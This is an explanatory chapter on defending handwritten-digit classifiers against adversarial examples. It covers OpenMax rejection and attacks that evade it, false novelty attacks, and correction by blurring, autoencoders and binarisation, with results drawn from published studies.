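Rejecting images whose largest softmax probability is low catches uncertain predictions, but it can miss unfamiliar images, which may still get a high probability. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so an image that produces a logit of 40 for the digit 8 and 20 for every other digit gets a probability of nearly 1 for 8, even if no training image produced similar logits. Researchers call the danger of labelling inputs far from all the training data "open space risk".

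Whether an adversarial example counts as "far" depends on how distance is measured. An attacked 3 is very close to an ordinary 3 when their pixels are compared. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) proposed measuring distance between logits instead. They hoped that an image which the network classifies as an 8, but which doesn't look like one, would produce an unusual pattern across all the logits. For example, an ordinary 8 might reliably produce a moderate logit for 3 because the shapes are similar, and an attack that only raises the logit for 8 may not reproduce that pattern.

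### How OpenMax works

OpenMax replaces the softmax formula in a trained network without retraining it. The preparation takes three steps. First, the designer runs the training images through the network, keeps those it classifies correctly, and averages their logit vectors for each digit $j$. This average, $\mu_j$, is a list of ten numbers that describes a typical example of that digit.

Second, the designer measures how far the logits of each correctly classified training image lie from the average for its digit. Bendale and Boult combined straight-line distance with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two vectors. They found that straight-line distance alone did almost as well. Cosine distance alone would miss logits that are unusual only in size, because multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it unchanged.

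Third, the designer fits a Weibull distribution to the largest of these distances. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, suggests this family of curves for modelling extremes. In one ImageNet category that Bendale and Boult used to illustrate their software, the network had classified 1,224 of 1,300 training images correctly, and only the 20 farthest from the average entered the fit. The fitted curve turns a distance $d$ into a number between 0 and 1:

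$$F_j(d) = 1 - \exp\left[-\left(\frac{d-\tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}\right]$$

Here $\tau_j$ sets where the curve starts, $\lambda_j$ sets how far it stretches, and $\kappa_j$ sets its shape. $F_j$ is 0 below $\tau_j$, and a value near 1 means the image is farther from the average than almost any correctly classified training example.

When a new image arrives, OpenMax ranks the classes by their logits $v_j$ and revises the top α of them. The class in place $i$ keeps a share

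$$\omega = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\,F(d)$$

of its logit, where $d$ is the distance from the image's logits to that class's average. The fraction in front makes the revision strongest for the leading class. OpenMax then adds up everything it has removed and uses the total as the logit for "unknown":

$$\hat v_j = \omega_j v_j, \qquad \hat v_{\text{unknown}} = \sum_j (1-\omega_j)\,v_j$$

Finally, OpenMax applies the softmax formula to all eleven revised logits. It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the winning digit's probability is below a threshold ε. The second rule catches images that only weakly resemble a known class.

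The formula for ω in Bendale and Boult's paper differs from the one above because it has $\exp[\ldots]$ in place of the Weibull function, $1-\exp[\ldots]$, which their text specifies. As printed, a class would keep its whole logit when the image is infinitely far from the class average and lose most of it when the image is close, the reverse of the intended effect. Yoshihashi, You and colleagues (2018), in *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition*, first state the weight in the consistent form, but make the same error when they write out the exponential. According to the documentation of *MeROS*, an open-source package inspired by OpenMax, the paper contains "apparent inconsistencies/errors/typos", and a large Weibull value should reduce a class's score.

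### A ten-digit example

Suppose an average 8 produces logits of 10 for 8, 4 for 3 and 0 for every other digit, and an average 3 produces the same logits with the values for 8 and 3 swapped. Suppose also that distance is straight-line distance and both Weibull curves have τ = 2, λ = 1.5 and κ = 2. With α = 10, the leading class can lose up to 90% of its logit and the runner-up up to 80%.

An attacker alters an image of a 3 until its logits are 9 for the digit 8, 8 for the digit 3 and 0 for the rest. Softmax labels it an 8 with probability 0.73. The image's distance from the average 8 is $\sqrt{1^2+4^2}$, or 4.1, which gives a Weibull value of 0.87, so OpenMax lowers the logit for 8 from 9 to 2.0. The image is also 5.4 from the average 3, so the logit for 3 falls from 8 to 1.6. OpenMax uses the total it removed, 13.4, as the logit for "unknown", which gets a probability above 0.999.

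The table compares this image with three others that the network labels as 8:

| Image | Logit for 8 | Logit for 3 | Each other logit | Distance from average 8 | OpenMax probability of 8 | OpenMax probability of "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 8 | 10 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| Attacked 3 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 4.1 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |
| Attacked 3 that imitates an average 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.001 |
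| Image with extreme logits | 15 | −5 | −5 | 17.5 | 0.83 | 0.002 |

The third image shows the basic weakness of OpenMax. The method uses only an image's logits, so if an attacker can give an image the same logits as an ordinary 8, both images get the same result.

The fourth image shows a flaw in OpenMax's arithmetic that is particularly relevant to digits. The image lies far from every class average, yet OpenMax accepts it because negative logits lower the "unknown" score. The leading class adds 13.5 to that score, and the other nine together subtract 18. Scaling up all the logits raises OpenMax's confidence in the 8, although it moves the image farther from the averages. Bendale and Boult offered a proof that OpenMax limits open space risk, but it doesn't address negative logits.

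On ImageNet, OpenMax revises ten of the 1,000 classes, and the logits it revises will usually be positive. With ten digits, revising ten classes means revising all of them, including any with negative logits. Yoshihashi and colleagues dropped the rank fraction in their MNIST tests because it brought no improvement with so few classes. Without that fraction, all ten digits would tie at about 0.1 for the fourth image, and a threshold ε above that would reject the image. "OpenMax" therefore covers several implementations, and the differences between them matter. For example, *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) measured scaled cosine distances in the layer before the logits.

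### What Bendale and Boult showed

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories. They used AlexNet, a widely available network that classified about 57% of validation photographs correctly. The test set of 80,000 images contained 50,000 validation photographs from the 1,000 known categories, 15,000 photographs from 360 categories not used in training, and 15,000 "fooling" images. A fooling image is a pattern or texture that means nothing to a person but that a network assigns to some category with near certainty.

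OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these images correctly than softmax with the best rejection threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points, and 9,847 more than the network without rejection, a gain of 12.3 points. It was especially good at rejecting fooling images. An algorithm that produces a fooling image raises one class's score without adjusting the scores of related classes, so the logits differ greatly from that class's average logits.

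Fitting the Weibull curves to more than 20 distances per class made OpenMax reject more unknown and fooling images, but it also made OpenMax reject more valid photographs, and overall performance fell. Choosing the settings also required a sample of unknown images, so a designer who didn't know what unknown inputs would look like would have had to guess.

None of the 80,000 images was an adversarial example. Bendale and Boult showed one, a hammerhead shark altered so that the network classified it as a scuba diver. OpenMax rejected the altered image, but accepted it as a hammerhead after it was blurred. They did not run an experiment on adversarial examples because they thought the result would depend mainly on which attacks they chose. OpenMax will probably reject a shark altered to be classified as a baseball, because the two classes have very different logits, but they predicted that it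 would fail on a hammerhead altered to be classified as a great white shark.

Other authors have sometimes given OpenMax more credit than this. Rozsa, Günther and Boult wrote in 2017 that the original paper had reported results on adversarial images. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, says that a method whose description matches OpenMax effectively rejected "many adversarial images". *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) says that OpenMax doesn't directly focus on recognising adversarial inputs, which is closer to the evidence.

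"Towards Open Set Deep Networks" suggests that attacked digits would be harder to reject than attacked ImageNet images. It argues that an attacker on ImageNet has to get one score high while keeping the other 999 in proportion, which greatly reduces the number of images that would work. An attacker on MNIST has only nine other scores to manage. Several pairs of digits, such as 3 and 8 or 4 and 9, also look alike. Attacks between similar classes, such as two kinds of shark, are harder to detect than attacks between dissimilar ones, such as a shark and a baseball.

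### An attack that imitates the averages

Rozsa and colleagues, one of whom had co-invented OpenMax, carried out the missing experiment with LOTS, the attack that pushes all the logits towards a chosen pattern $t$. It uses the gradient of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert t - v(x)\rVert^2$$

with respect to the pixels, where $v(x)$ is the image's logit vector. Each step moves the image towards the target pattern, with the largest pixel change set to one grey level out of 255. The attack stops as soon as the system returns the target label, and counts as a failure after 500 steps.

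They used two kinds of target. The first sets the desired class's logit to 100 and all the others to −100. The second is the average logit vector that OpenMax stores for the desired class, as in the third row of the ten-digit example.

The network was GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The twelve starting images were eight photographs, two fooling patterns and two squares of random noise. For each one they tried to reach every other category, about 1,000 attempts per image. The table gives the share of categories reached, as a range over the twelve images with the average in brackets:

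| Final layer | Target: high score for one class | Target: the class average |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 99.0–100% (99.8%) | 95.0–100% (98.3%) |
| OpenMax | 64.5–91.0% (79.9%) | 94.7–100% (98.3%) |

OpenMax blocked about a fifth of the blunt attack's attempts, but it had no advantage over softmax when the attacker aimed at the class averages. The alterations were also no more visible. On a similarity measure that Rozsa and colleagues designed to follow human vision, where 1 means identical, the photographs altered to fool OpenMax averaged between 0.991 and 0.997. These scores did not differ significantly from those of images that fooled softmax in the same way.

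All the attempts in the test started from only twelve images. Rozsa and colleagues also left out part of the defence, the threshold ε, and took whichever class had the highest probability. In one successful attack, OpenMax labelled a stingray a goldfish with a probability of only 0.289, which a threshold of 0.3 would have rejected. But the attack stopped as soon as the label changed. An attacker who expected a threshold could continue towards the goldfish average, where OpenMax would assign that class a higher probability, though this would alter the image somewhat more.

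An attempt in this experiment failed if OpenMax never returned the category the attacker wanted. OpenMax may have returned another wrong category instead of rejecting the image, so the 79.9% figure doesn't imply a detection rate of 20.1%.

The attacker needs very little knowledge of OpenMax. Rozsa and colleagues computed the exact class averages, but they expected that averaging the logits of several ordinary images of the target class would work about as well, which requires only the network and a few images of the target digit.

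### OpenMax on handwritten digits

Most tests of OpenMax on MNIST involve unfamiliar images rather than attacked ones. Yoshihashi and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on all ten digits and then mixed the 10,000 test digits with 10,000 unknown images. They scored each system by its F1, which combines missed and mistaken answers into one number with 1 as the best, averaged over the ten digits and "unknown":

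| Unknown images | Softmax with threshold | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters from other alphabets | 0.592 | 0.680 |
| Digits superimposed on random noise | 0.641 | 0.720 |
| Random noise alone | 0.826 | 0.890 |

OpenMax did better each time, but it still made many errors on the foreign characters, the most realistic of the three. The test counts noisy digits as unknown, so a system loses points for correctly reading a 3 on a noisy background, even though a supporter of correction would count that answer as a success.

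When the unknown images are digits held out of training, the scores are much higher. Yoshihashi and colleagues list an AUC of 0.981 for OpenMax in this kind of test and between 0.984 and 0.991 for three newer methods, with differences within the margin of error. Simpler measures do nearly as well. *TriScore* (2026), which tests methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, gives an AUC of 0.961 for the largest softmax probability and 0.977 for the largest logit in a similar MNIST test. The networks differ, so these figures don't rank the methods precisely, but they make a large advantage from the Weibull step unlikely. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (2026) still uses OpenMax as a baseline, and OpenMax usually scores within about a point of the largest softmax probability there.

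Recognising held-out digits is also a different task from catching attacks. Nothing in the training of a network that has never seen a 7 pushes it to give a 7 the typical logits of a 1, whereas an attacker tries to produce such a match. Bisgin and colleagues noted that a method which only processes a finished network's outputs can't separate known from unknown images when they overlap in the features the network has learned. Attacks like LOTS are designed to create that overlap.

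Results for OpenMax on attacked MNIST digits are scarce. Miller and colleagues compared it with their own detector, and OpenMax did worse even though they chose its settings using more than 100 labelled attacked images.

### Training the network to say "unknown"

A designer can train the network itself to reject images, instead of adding a test to a finished network. The simplest way is to add an eleventh output, often called a garbage class, and train it on images that aren't digits. Bisgin and colleagues trace this idea back to 1990. Another option is to keep the ten outputs and train the network to spread its probability evenly over them when the image isn't a digit, so that no digit gets a high score.

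In tests on ImageNet categories, Bisgin and colleagues found that training for even probabilities improved almost every rejection method they combined it with, with OpenMax among those that benefited most. Most methods rejected the kinds of unknown images used in training but tended to do poorly on new kinds. *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification* (2017) reports that on MNIST, a softmax network also trained on artificially generated unknown characters was competitive with OpenMax, so on digits the extra training examples helped about as much as the distance calculation.

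In 2017, Hossein Hosseini and colleagues applied the eleventh-class idea to attacks. They trained a network on altered images and assigned part of the target probability to a "null" class, with a larger share for larger alterations. The network should still classify a barely altered 3 as a 3, but give null most of the probability for a heavily altered one. This fits the view that a system should reject an image only when the alteration is large enough to make the label doubtful. They were mainly concerned with attackers who can't see the network's weights and prepare images on a substitute network, hoping to fool the real one too.

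A null class offers less protection against an attacker who has the weights, because its score is one more logit whose gradient the attacker can compute. The Carlini-Wagner attack already alters the image to make the target's logit the highest, so it can account for the null logit without modification. Whether the attack then needs a visibly larger alteration depends on the training and has to be measured.

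Rozsa and Boult took the idea of open space risk inside the network in 2019. The units in most networks respond more strongly the larger their input becomes, without limit, so an attacker can always gain by pushing harder. They replaced the usual response with a "tent":

$$f(z) = \max(0,\ \delta - |z|)$$

The unit's response peaks at δ when its input $z$ is zero and falls to zero once $z$ is more than δ away in either direction, so an unusually strong signal switches the unit off. On MNIST, the reported average accuracy was 91.8% against six attacks that used the network's weights. The network uses the reasoning of open-set recognition to keep the label correct rather than to reject images.

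The tent's slope is exactly zero outside the range from −δ to δ, so no gradient passes through units in that state. This calls for caution because defensive distillation, which stopped FGSM through vanishing gradients, offered almost no real protection. Ruling out the same problem for tents would require attacks that don't depend on the gradient.

### Attacks on open-set scores

Many recent open-set systems use simpler scores than OpenMax, such as the largest logit, and reject an image when the score is low. These scores are easy to attack because raising the logit of the wrong digit both produces the wrong label and raises the score, so a single objective defeats the classifier and the rejection rule. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, increasing κ has this effect, and the attacker doesn't need to know about the defence. With OpenMax, the two aims can conflict, because raising a logit well above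 the class average increases the image's distance from that average and makes rejection more likely.

Enevoldsen and colleagues, whose attack made unfamiliar objects look familiar to scores of this kind, also studied the reverse, which they call a false novelty attack. It alters an image from a known class so that the system rejects it. This matters to the argument about safe fallbacks because an attacker can stop a cheque reader from working without making it read 3 as 8. The attacker only has to make ordinary 3s look unfamiliar, and the system then sends every cheque to a clerk. Under a scoring rule that counts the rejection of any altered image as a success, that system would get full marks. If an honest person sent the digit and still needs it read, the system would defeat the attack by recovering the label, because rejecting the image is what the attacker wants.

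## The case for correcting: blurring the image before classifying it

Supporters of correction want the system to read an attacked digit because a person still can, and they expect the alteration to be easy to remove. Attacks such as FGSM and L-BFGS make small changes to many pixels, and neighbouring changes often go in opposite directions. A pen stroke is usually a few pixels wide and has similar brightness along its length. Blurring evens out differences between neighbouring pixels, so it should weaken the alteration far more than the stroke. Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, blurred attacked MNIST digits and concluded that the noise "mostly resides in high-frequency domain", meaning that it varies over distances of a few pixels. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter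 Statistics*, also made a comparison with human sight, arguing that people take in a large area at once and don't care what happens inside a patch of 3 by 3 pixels.

Blurring is also fast, and the classifier needs no retraining. In *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026) measured 0.15 milliseconds per photograph for a Gaussian blur and at least 390 milliseconds for classification.

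### Mean, Gaussian and median filters

All the common blurring filters compute a new value for each pixel from a small window around it. A mean filter takes the plain average of the window. A Gaussian filter takes a weighted average in which nearer pixels count for more. Both use the same formula, a convolution:

$$f'(m,n) = \sum_{s}\sum_{t} w(s,t)\, f(m-s,\,n-t)$$

Here $f$ is the image and the weights $w$ add up to one. In a 3 by 3 mean filter every weight is 1/9. In a Gaussian filter the weights follow a bell curve, proportional to $e^{-(s^2+t^2)/2\sigma^2}$, where σ sets the curve's width. Window size and σ are separate settings. If σ is small, enlarging the window adds little blur because the outer weights are close to zero.

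A median filter sorts the values in the window and keeps the middle one. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) recommend it in *Feature Squeezing* for isolated black or white pixels ("salt-and-pepper noise"), which it removes while keeping edges sharp.

### A 3 by 3 filter worked by hand

Suppose an attack shifts each of nine mid-grey pixels up or down by ε, and a mean filter then averages them. If all nine shifts have the same sign, the average shift is still ε, so the filter doesn't reduce it. If five go up and four go down, the average shift is $(5-4)\varepsilon/9$, or ε/9. With ε at 0.25, that is 0.028, about seven grey levels out of 255.

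The blur lowers an isolated white pixel on a black background from 1 to 1/9 and raises its eight neighbours from 0 to 1/9. A straight stroke one pixel wide puts three white pixels in each three-by-three window it crosses, so it becomes three pixels wide and a third as bright. A stroke three pixels wide keeps its full brightness along the centre.

The table gives the centre pixel's value after each filter. The Gaussian filter has weights of 4/16 in the centre, 2/16 at the sides and 1/16 at the corners.

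| Pattern | Before | Mean | Gaussian | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine equal shifts | ε | ε | ε | ε |
| Chequerboard of shifts, five up and four down | ε | ε/9 | 0 | ε |
| Isolated white pixel | 1 | 1/9 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Stroke one pixel wide | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Centre of a stroke three pixels wide | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mean and Gaussian filters suit attacks that leave a speckled haze, and the median filter suits attacks like JSMA that turn a few pixels white. Each can damage a thin digit. The median filter deletes a one-pixel stroke. The mean filter brightens a one-pixel black gap between two broad strokes from 0 to 2/3, and such a gap may be all that separates a 3 from an 8.

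Blurring is less effective than the chequerboard row suggests, partly because most MNIST pixels are black and clipping cancels any darkening. If an attack brightens five neighbouring background pixels and darkens four, clipping leaves five at ε and four at 0, and the mean filter turns them into an even grey of 5ε/9.

The other complication is that an attack need not be fine-grained. In the linear 3-or-7 classifier, FGSM at 0.25 shifted the score by 1.96. If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, a mean filter cuts that shift to about a ninth, or 0.22. If the weights form broad patches of one sign, most of the shift remains. How much blurring helps therefore depends on how often the network's slopes change sign from one pixel to the next, which only an experiment can determine.

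### Gu and Rigazio's experiment on digits

Gu and Rigazio attacked four MNIST networks with L-BFGS. Two were fully connected, with two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units. The third was built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and the fourth had two convolutional layers. To save time, they used one value of the constant $c$ for each network instead of searching for the best value for each image. They chose the value that kept the alterations smallest while still fooling the network at least 99% of the time.

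The average distortion was between 0.084 and 0.098. The paper's formula gives the mean squared change per pixel, but the values resemble the root mean squares that Szegedy and colleagues reported, so the formula is probably missing a square root. If so, the alterations had an L2 norm of about 2.4 to 2.7.

They then applied a Gaussian blur with a window 5 or 11 pixels wide and classified the digits again. The table gives the percentage of digits each network misread:

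| Network | Ordinary, no blur | Ordinary, 5 | Ordinary, 11 | Attacked, no blur | Attacked, 5 | Attacked, 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.8 | 2.6 | 11.3 | 99.9 | 43.5 | 62.8 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.6 | 2.5 | 14.8 | 99.9 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| Autoencoder-based | 2.0 | 3.2 | 16.6 | 99.6 | 68.3 | 78.8 |
| Convolutional | 0.9 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 100 | 53.8 | 43.8 |

Blurring corrected the labels of a large share of the attacked digits in every row, and with the smaller window it did little harm to ordinary ones. But even in the best result, 43.5% of attacked digits still had a wrong label. A system that only corrects would pass those labels on without warning.

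Gu and Rigazio's view that convolution helped holds only for the larger window. With the smaller one, the convolutional network misclassified more attacked digits than either of the plain fully connected networks. The larger window, at 11 pixels, covers more than a third of the image's width, and the convolutional network did better there because it handled heavy blur better. It misclassified 4.0% of ordinary digits at that blur, compared with at least 11.3% for the other networks. In those three networks, the damage to the digits outweighed the benefit of any extra noise the larger window removed.

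Whether blurring reduces total errors depends on how common attacks are. For the convolutional network, the smaller window raises accuracy on attacked digits by 46.2 points and lowers it on ordinary ones by 0.3 points, so it reduces total errors if more than about one digit in 155 is attacked. The larger window leads to fewer errors than the smaller one only if more than about 22% of the digits are attacked.

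They also tried adding random noise, hoping to move the image out of the network's blind spot, and averaged the predictions over 20 runs. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 in the input and all the hidden layers, the convolutional network recovered more than 35% of attacked digits, with a similarly small loss of accuracy on ordinary ones.

### Cleaning digits with an autoencoder

A blur filter applies the same rule to pen strokes and noise, whereas an autoencoder can learn what digits look like and use this to rebuild them. Gu and Rigazio trained an autoencoder that compressed each image's 784 pixels to 128 numbers and then expanded them again. They trained it to turn attacked digits back into the originals and to leave ordinary digits unchanged.

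Cleaning the images with an autoencoder worked much better than blurring them. The convolutional network misread 2.6% of its attacked digits after an autoencoder trained on such digits had cleaned them, and 1.1% of ordinary digits. An autoencoder trained on attacks against one network also cleaned attacks against the other three, with error rates between 2.2% and 9.2% across all combinations.

To avoid needing examples of the attack in advance, Gu and Rigazio trained a second kind of autoencoder, a denoising autoencoder, only on digits with random noise added. When the training noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the four networks misread between 4.9% and 11.5% of attacked digits; when it was 0.5, they misread between 10.0% and 16.3%. The alterations evidently had a simple enough structure for an autoencoder trained on random noise to remove most of them, at least when the attacker had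 targeted the classifier alone. An attack computed through the autoencoder and classifier together succeeded with even smaller alterations.

### Why photographs tolerate more blur

Li and Li tested a mean filter on photographs from ImageNet that they had attacked with L-BFGS. They scored top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct category is among the network's five best guesses. The attack had brought accuracy down to almost zero:

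| Processing of attacked photographs | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3 by 3 mean filter | 73.0% |
| 5 by 5 mean filter | 68.0% |
| Foveation (cropping to the main object) | 82.6% |
| Unaltered photographs, for comparison | 86.5% |

Their explanation, as in the worked example, is that the upward and downward changes average out. They called the experiment "overly simplistic" and meant it mainly as evidence that networks rely too much on tiny local patterns.

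The same filter blurs a digit more severely than a photograph, because three pixels are 11% of the width of an MNIST image but only about 1% of the width of an ImageNet photograph, which networks usually receive at 224 pixels across. Attacks also alter digits more. In one pair of examples in *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017), the attack on a digit had to be at least 50 times as strong as the attack on a colour photograph. An attacked digit therefore has more noise, and its detail is finer relative to the filter, which may be why Gu and Rigazio's recovery rates were lower.

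Li and Li filtered only images that their detector had already flagged, so their 73.0% doesn't reflect how filtering affects accuracy on ordinary photographs, which blurring can lower sharply. In *Blurring Fools the Network*, Zhao and Li (2020) used Gaussian blur as an attack on 250 ImageNet photographs, adjusting σ to cause misclassification. Two standard networks misclassified 44.1% and 47.6% of the images with a 3 by 3 window, and more than 95% with a 9 by 9 window. Zhao and Li started from a σ of 10, at which a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter is practically a mean filter. These error rates are based on each network's single best guess, so they aren't directly comparable with Li and Li's top-5 scores.

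More recent results on photographs are weaker than Li and Li's. Mukta and colleagues used FGSM to attack 500 photographs that three networks had all classified correctly. Even at the smallest attack strength, the best Gaussian blur restored 29.1% for ResNet50, a widely used network, and a 5 by 5 median filter restored 22.1%. *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) reports that Gaussian smoothing rescued 29.8% of attacked images in tests on fracture X-rays.

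For EfficientNetB0, a compact network, Mukta and colleagues found that blurring restored at most 0.6%, which they attributed to the network's architecture. That result looks doubtful. The attack altered the photographs by about an eighth of one grey level, so a blurred attacked photograph should be nearly identical to the blurred original. Yet with the strongest blur, the network classified 63.2% of the originals correctly and 0.4% of the attacked photographs. Mukta and colleagues report that the network's internal scaling of its input distorted their measures of image quality, and a scaling fault may also have affected the attack.

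### Removing the alteration or just disturbing it

A classifier may label an attacked image correctly after blurring even if the blur didn't remove the alteration. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes leaves the image barely inside the wrong class, where almost any further change may push it back out.

Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, provide the clearest evidence for this. They wanted to know whether an attacked digit would survive being photographed or scanned. They printed an image, scanned it back in, measured what had happened to it, and then imitated those changes in software on 10,000 attacked digits of each kind. The attacks were FGSM and the fast gradient value method, each at the smallest strength that changed the label. The table gives the percentage of digits that their original network then read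 correctly:

| Change to the image | Ordinary digits | FGSM | Fast gradient value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.96 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift right by one pixel | 94.95 | 65.29 | 68.26 |
| Random noise | 98.95 | 28.41 | 57.84 |
| Slight blur | 98.70 | 58.60 | 64.77 |
| Crop by one pixel and resize | 98.35 | 78.28 | 76.16 |
| All four together | 97.66 | 79.68 | 71.29 |
| Conversion to black and white | 98.76 | 99.24 | 99.24 |

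Shifting the whole image one pixel to the right removes almost none of the attack's noise, because the noise moves with the digit. Yet the shift corrected more attacked digits than the blur did, so most of the blur's effect in this test could come from disturbing a fragile attack. Averaging the network's outputs over five slightly different crops did better than either, with 90.94% on FGSM and 81.66% on fast gradient value, and lost 0.3 points on ordinary digits.

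Blurring can also correct an attack that leaves no haze. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, bent the digits slightly instead of changing their brightness. Each pixel takes its value from a point a short distance away, and a penalty keeps neighbouring displacements similar, so the result resembles slightly different handwriting. A 3 by 3 mean filter restored 59.00%, 64.22% and 79.71% of the attacked digits on three MNIST networks, compared with about 70% for FGSM. This suggests that blurring does more than average out speckle, since this attack adds none. Xiao and colleagues ran their attack with κ at 0, so it stopped at the class boundary. When they computed the attack through the filter, it succeeded nearly every time.

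Attacks that go further past the boundary should be harder to undo, and Xu and colleagues tested such attacks on digits. They tuned each attack to produce confident wrong answers and ran it on 100 MNIST digits. The Carlini-Wagner and JSMA rows below are for attacks that aimed at the next digit up, such as 4 for a 3. The figures are percentages read correctly:

| Attack | No filter | Median 2 by 2 | Median 3 by 3 | Black and white |
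|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54 | 61 | 59 | 92 |
| Iterated FGSM | 9 | 16 | 14 | 87 |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 0 | 70 | 43 | 100 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0 | 51 | 51 | 83 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 0 | 39 | 67 | 0 |
| JSMA | 27 | 62 | 82 | 50 |
| Ordinary digits | 99.43 | 99.28 | 98.95 | 99.33 |

The median filter was most useful against the attacks that change few pixels, and it barely helped against the two forms of FGSM. Both results fit the worked example, where the median removed an isolated pixel and left a five-four split unchanged. A mean or Gaussian filter might have done better against FGSM, but Xu and colleagues didn't try one on digits. They mainly used filters to detect attacks, and didn't recommend any filter as a defence by itself.

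### Training the classifier on blurred images

Blurring lowers a network's accuracy partly because the network has not been trained on blurred images. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) reports that networks trained on sharp photographs become unreliable on blurred ones, and that brief further training on blurred examples restores much of the lost accuracy.

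Graese and colleagues did this for digits by continuing to train their network on 60,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 that had gone through all four simulated scanning changes, including the blur. Its accuracy on slightly blurred ordinary digits rose from 98.70% to 99.14%, just above its 99.09% on sharp ones.

The benefit against attacks is harder to judge. The retrained network classified 56.93% of the FGSM digits correctly with no filter, and blurring them first raised that only to 59.83%. The attacker had computed those images for the old weights, and many of them didn't fool the retrained network. Graese and colleagues didn't attack the retrained network itself, so their experiment can't show whether training on blurred digits makes a network harder to fool.

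Researchers have studied blurring more closely on photographs. In *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023), networks learned from images that imitate what the retina captures, with blur and colour loss that vary across the picture. They scored 12 to 25 percentage points higher on attacked photographs than the same kind of network trained normally. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) tests a filter that preserves edges by averaging each pixel mainly with neighbours of similar brightness. The filter improved accuracy against only some attacks when used in both training and classification, whereas random noise helped against all of them.

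The blur can also be applied inside the network. In *BlurNet*, Raju and Lipasti (2019) studied stop signs with black and white stickers that make a classifier misread them. They blurred the output of the network's first layer. In a test with attacks prepared on a different network, this worked better than blurring the photograph.

### Black and white instead of blur

The most successful correction in both digit tables is binarisation, or conversion to black and white, which sets every pixel above a cut-off to 1 and every other pixel to 0. With the cut-off at 0.5, an attack that changes pixels by 0.3 can't push a black pixel above the cut-off or a white one below it. Binarisation barely changes ordinary digits because they are nearly black and white already. After binarisation, Xu and colleagues' network correctly classified 93.03% of all 10,000 test digits under FGSM at 0.3.

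The cut-off is critical. Goel (2020), in *An Empirical Review of Adversarial Defenses*, set it at 30% of full brightness. Against FGSM at a strength of 0.1, the filter raised accuracy from 23% to 91%. At a strength of 0.3, accuracy fell to 5%, worse than guessing, because many background pixels reached the cut-off and the filter turned them fully white.

Using more grey levels weakens the protection. Hummel and colleagues rounded PGD-attacked digits to 16 levels, and accuracy at a limit of 0.15 rose only from 32.47% to 46.56%. Sixteen levels are 0.067 apart, so a black pixel that the attack raised to 0.15 rounds to about 0.13 and keeps most of the change.

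Liang and colleagues designed a system that chooses the treatment for each image, which they call adaptive noise reduction. It measures how varied the image is by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=0}^{255} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels at grey level $i$. An image with 80% black pixels and the rest spread evenly over 64 greys has an entropy of about 1.9. Below 4, the system reduces the image to two levels and doesn't blur it. Between 4 and 5 it uses four levels. Above 5 it uses six and also applies a smoothing filter, but for each pixel it keeps whichever result, smoothed or unsmoothed, is closer to the original value. Liang and colleagues left simple images such as digits unblurred because smoothing could erase details that the classifier needs.

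The reported recovery rates on digits are high, though they include only attacked images whose label changed after processing. If the others are counted as failures, the system restored 94% of successful FGSM attacks at 0.2 and 88% at 0.4. For the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, it restored 92% with κ at 0 and 87% with κ at 4. It also changed the label of about 0.9% of ordinary digits in the Carlini-Wagner test.

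In the L0 Carlini-Wagner row, binarisation restored the correct label to none of the 100 digits, because a black pixel that the attacker has turned white stays white. Graese and colleagues suggested that the speck removal common in document scanning would remove most of this noise, and the median filter's 67% on the same attack gives that some support. Such severe rounding doesn't work on its own for colour photographs. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reduced photographs to two levels with a technique that spreads each pixel's rounding error to its neighbours, which left a classifier only 27.52% accurate on ordinary images. Adding a Gaussian blur afterwards raised its accuracy to 89.25%.

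Graese and colleagues concluded that for text, adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat", because scanning disturbs the alteration and ordinary document software then binarises the image. They made an exception for attackers who send a file directly, such as a customer who alters the amount of a deposit into their own account. Such a file avoids the accidental changes from printing and scanning. The bank can still binarise it, but the attacker can prepare the file with that step in mind.

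## Whether attacked digits look abnormal inside the network

A system can reject attacked digits only if they differ measurably from ordinary ones. The difference may be slight in the pixels, but by the last layer it is large enough to change the label. Several detectors therefore look for it in the hidden layers between the pixels and the logits. Their designers tested them mostly against attackers who did not know a detector was in use. Attackers who knew about the detectors later evaded the best-known ones.

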